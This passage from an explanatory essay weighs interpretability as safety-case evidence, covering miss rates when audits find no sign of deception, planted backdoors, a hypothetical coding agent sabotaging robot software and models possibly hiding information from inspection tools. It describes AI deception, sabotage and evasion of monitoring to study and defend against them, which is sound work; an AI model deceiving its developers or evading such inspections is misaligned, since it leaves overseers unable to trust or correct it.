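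The improvement doesn't seem to come from the models having privileged access to their own workings. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on data about itself and about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li, Guo and colleagues had reported signs of privileged access in a different task, so the question remains open, but these results can be explained without it.

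Yes-or-no predictions are also less useful than explanations, because the user must already have a possible cause in mind. Training the models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. When asked to explain answers that a hint had influenced, the larger Qwen model correctly attributed 68% of them to the hint, up from 59%, while the smaller one didn't improve. On the new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described edits that often didn't have the stated effect.

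### What a safety case needs

Even a correct explanation of one behaviour covers only a small part of what a developer must establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use and setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and several AI developers now include them in their policies.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people in a factory. The main claim might be that the agent's code will not cause a robot to injure anyone there. The argument might divide this into three smaller claims: that the agent has no tendency to sabotage its work, that reviewers would catch dangerous code, and that the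 robots would stop safely if reviewers missed it. Each needs its own evidence, such as test results, records of past reviews or trials of the emergency stop. The paper lists evidence about internal mechanisms as one of seven kinds.

Readings of internal states are most relevant to the claim about sabotage. If the readings were wrong, the reviewers and the emergency stop might still prevent an injury, so a safety case can use imperfect evidence as long as it doesn't depend on that evidence alone. The company also has to keep the safety case up to date. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier of a language model may make changes that the user can't control, in which case last month's readings could describe a different model.

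Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. They say the cases proposed for advanced AI argue that a finished model is safe because its developer hasn't found a problem with it. They compare this with aviation, where engines are safe because engineers took care to reduce the chance of harm throughout the design, not merely because planes didn't crash during tests. An AI developer would similarly have to show how it identified hazards and changed the training data, the design or its own practices in response, and keep doing this until the system goes out of use. Inspecting the model's activations just before release can't replace any of this work.

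### How much does finding nothing show?

An inspection that finds no dangerous mechanism is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found one. Let *p* be the chance, before the inspection, that a model has a dangerous tendency. Let *m* be the miss rate, which is the chance that the inspection finds nothing when the tendency is there, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when it isn't. After an inspection that finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is

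p·m / [p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose that one model in ten has the tendency and that there are no false alarms:

| Miss rate | Chance of the tendency before the inspection | Chance after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 10% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

The sentence "we found no sign of deception" would be true in every row, so a reader who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell whether the remaining risk is almost 9% or 0.1%.

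The first row uses the less favourable result from Anthropic's audits, where the auditor found the hidden cause in as few as 12% of attempts. This figure is only an illustration, because finding the cause was harder than noticing that something was wrong. Repeating the audit could lower the risk. If ten attempts each had an 88% chance of missing the problem, and their failures were independent, the chance of all ten missing it would be 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28, and the remaining risk would be 3%. But attempts with the same tool are likely to fail for the same reason, for example because the tool reads the wrong layer. Passing would be no evidence of safety if the inspection also gave a false alarm for 12% of harmless models, because dangerous and harmless models would then be equally likely to pass.

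Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with coverage. In their hypothetical example, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no deception circuit (a group of connected parts that together produce deception), but one may be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues want the report to state exactly what the researchers searched, such as the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. This is good advice, but readers can't work out the miss rate from coverage alone. A researcher can examine a dangerous mechanism and fail to recognise it, perhaps because an automatic label makes a feature sound harmless.

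Researchers may also search for deception mechanisms in a stand-in for the model. Sparse autoencoders and similar networks rebuild a model's activity from features that are easier to label, but they may compute that activity differently from the model. Finding no deception mechanism in the stand-in therefore doesn't show that the model has none.

Researchers can estimate a miss rate by planting faults in models and counting how many an inspection misses, much as Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps on networks they had randomised. The results from CHIVE suggest this estimate may be too optimistic. If extra training leaves traces that are easier to read than ordinary behaviour, a tool that finds 90% of planted faults could find a much smaller share of natural ones. A capable model might also learn to represent information in ways that a known tool can't read, and then the miss rate measured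 on an earlier model would no longer apply. Researchers therefore need to plant many kinds of fault, using different training methods, but the miss rate for natural faults will still be uncertain.

### Hopes and doubts

The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research published in 2025, includes safety cases in its plans, and interpretability is one possible source of evidence for them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a larger goal, which he compared to a brain scan for AI. He wanted developers to be able to examine a finished model for a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive or seek power, and set 2027 as the target for reliably detecting most of them.

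Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the available methods were unlikely to become reliable enough to show that a model is safe. These methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so they can't establish that something is absent. Nanda still supports the research because imperfect methods can usefully supplement other safeguards.

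In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues say many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". They want researchers to ask whether a method helps with a practical task, such as detecting deception, and whether a simpler method would work equally well. CHIVE is a test of this kind. The review also gives an example of how provisional a careful explanation can be, even for networks far smaller than the models people want to certify. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how such networks had learned a set of mathematical operations. Another team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete.

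The disagreement is partly about what the evidence needs to show. The classifier that detected the planted coding backdoor shows that internal states can reveal something ordinary tests miss, and finding the faulty training data behind the Russian answers was useful. A tool is useful to a developer if it detects some problems. But to support a claim that a model has no dangerous tendency, the tool must also rarely miss one, and neither the audits nor CHIVE comes close to showing this.

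### Testing the people who decide

A safety case also has to inform the person who approves the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that the link between having a good safety case and understanding the system is weakening. A good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system. Now a language model can produce a coherent one quickly, and a manager under pressure to release a product may approve it without understanding it.

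They propose two additional documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, sets out why the organisation's understanding is good enough for the decision. In it, the organisation checks whether its argument is coherent, rests on facts, and agrees with outside sources. It also lists the argument's simplifications and assesses whether each is close enough to the truth for this purpose. For example, if a safety case treated a description from a natural language autoencoder as a report of what the model was planning, the organisation would have to state this openly and defend it.

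The other document, a Personal Understanding Statement, covers the person who makes the decision. They have to show that they understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why the organisation framed the decision as it did. Tests would assess whether they can explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise it. They also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Tests are a better measure of understanding than the person's own confidence, because in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many people shown poor heat maps said they understood an AI whose decisions they could hardly predict.

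Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, and considered the danger that the agent would secretly pursue its own aims. The exercise led them to change the system's design and safety argument as well as the documents, and they count this as a success. They also applied the method to the much more uncertain argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They devised tests for the decision-maker but didn't give them to anyone, so it is still unknown whether the tests are practical or whether people who pass them make safer decisions.
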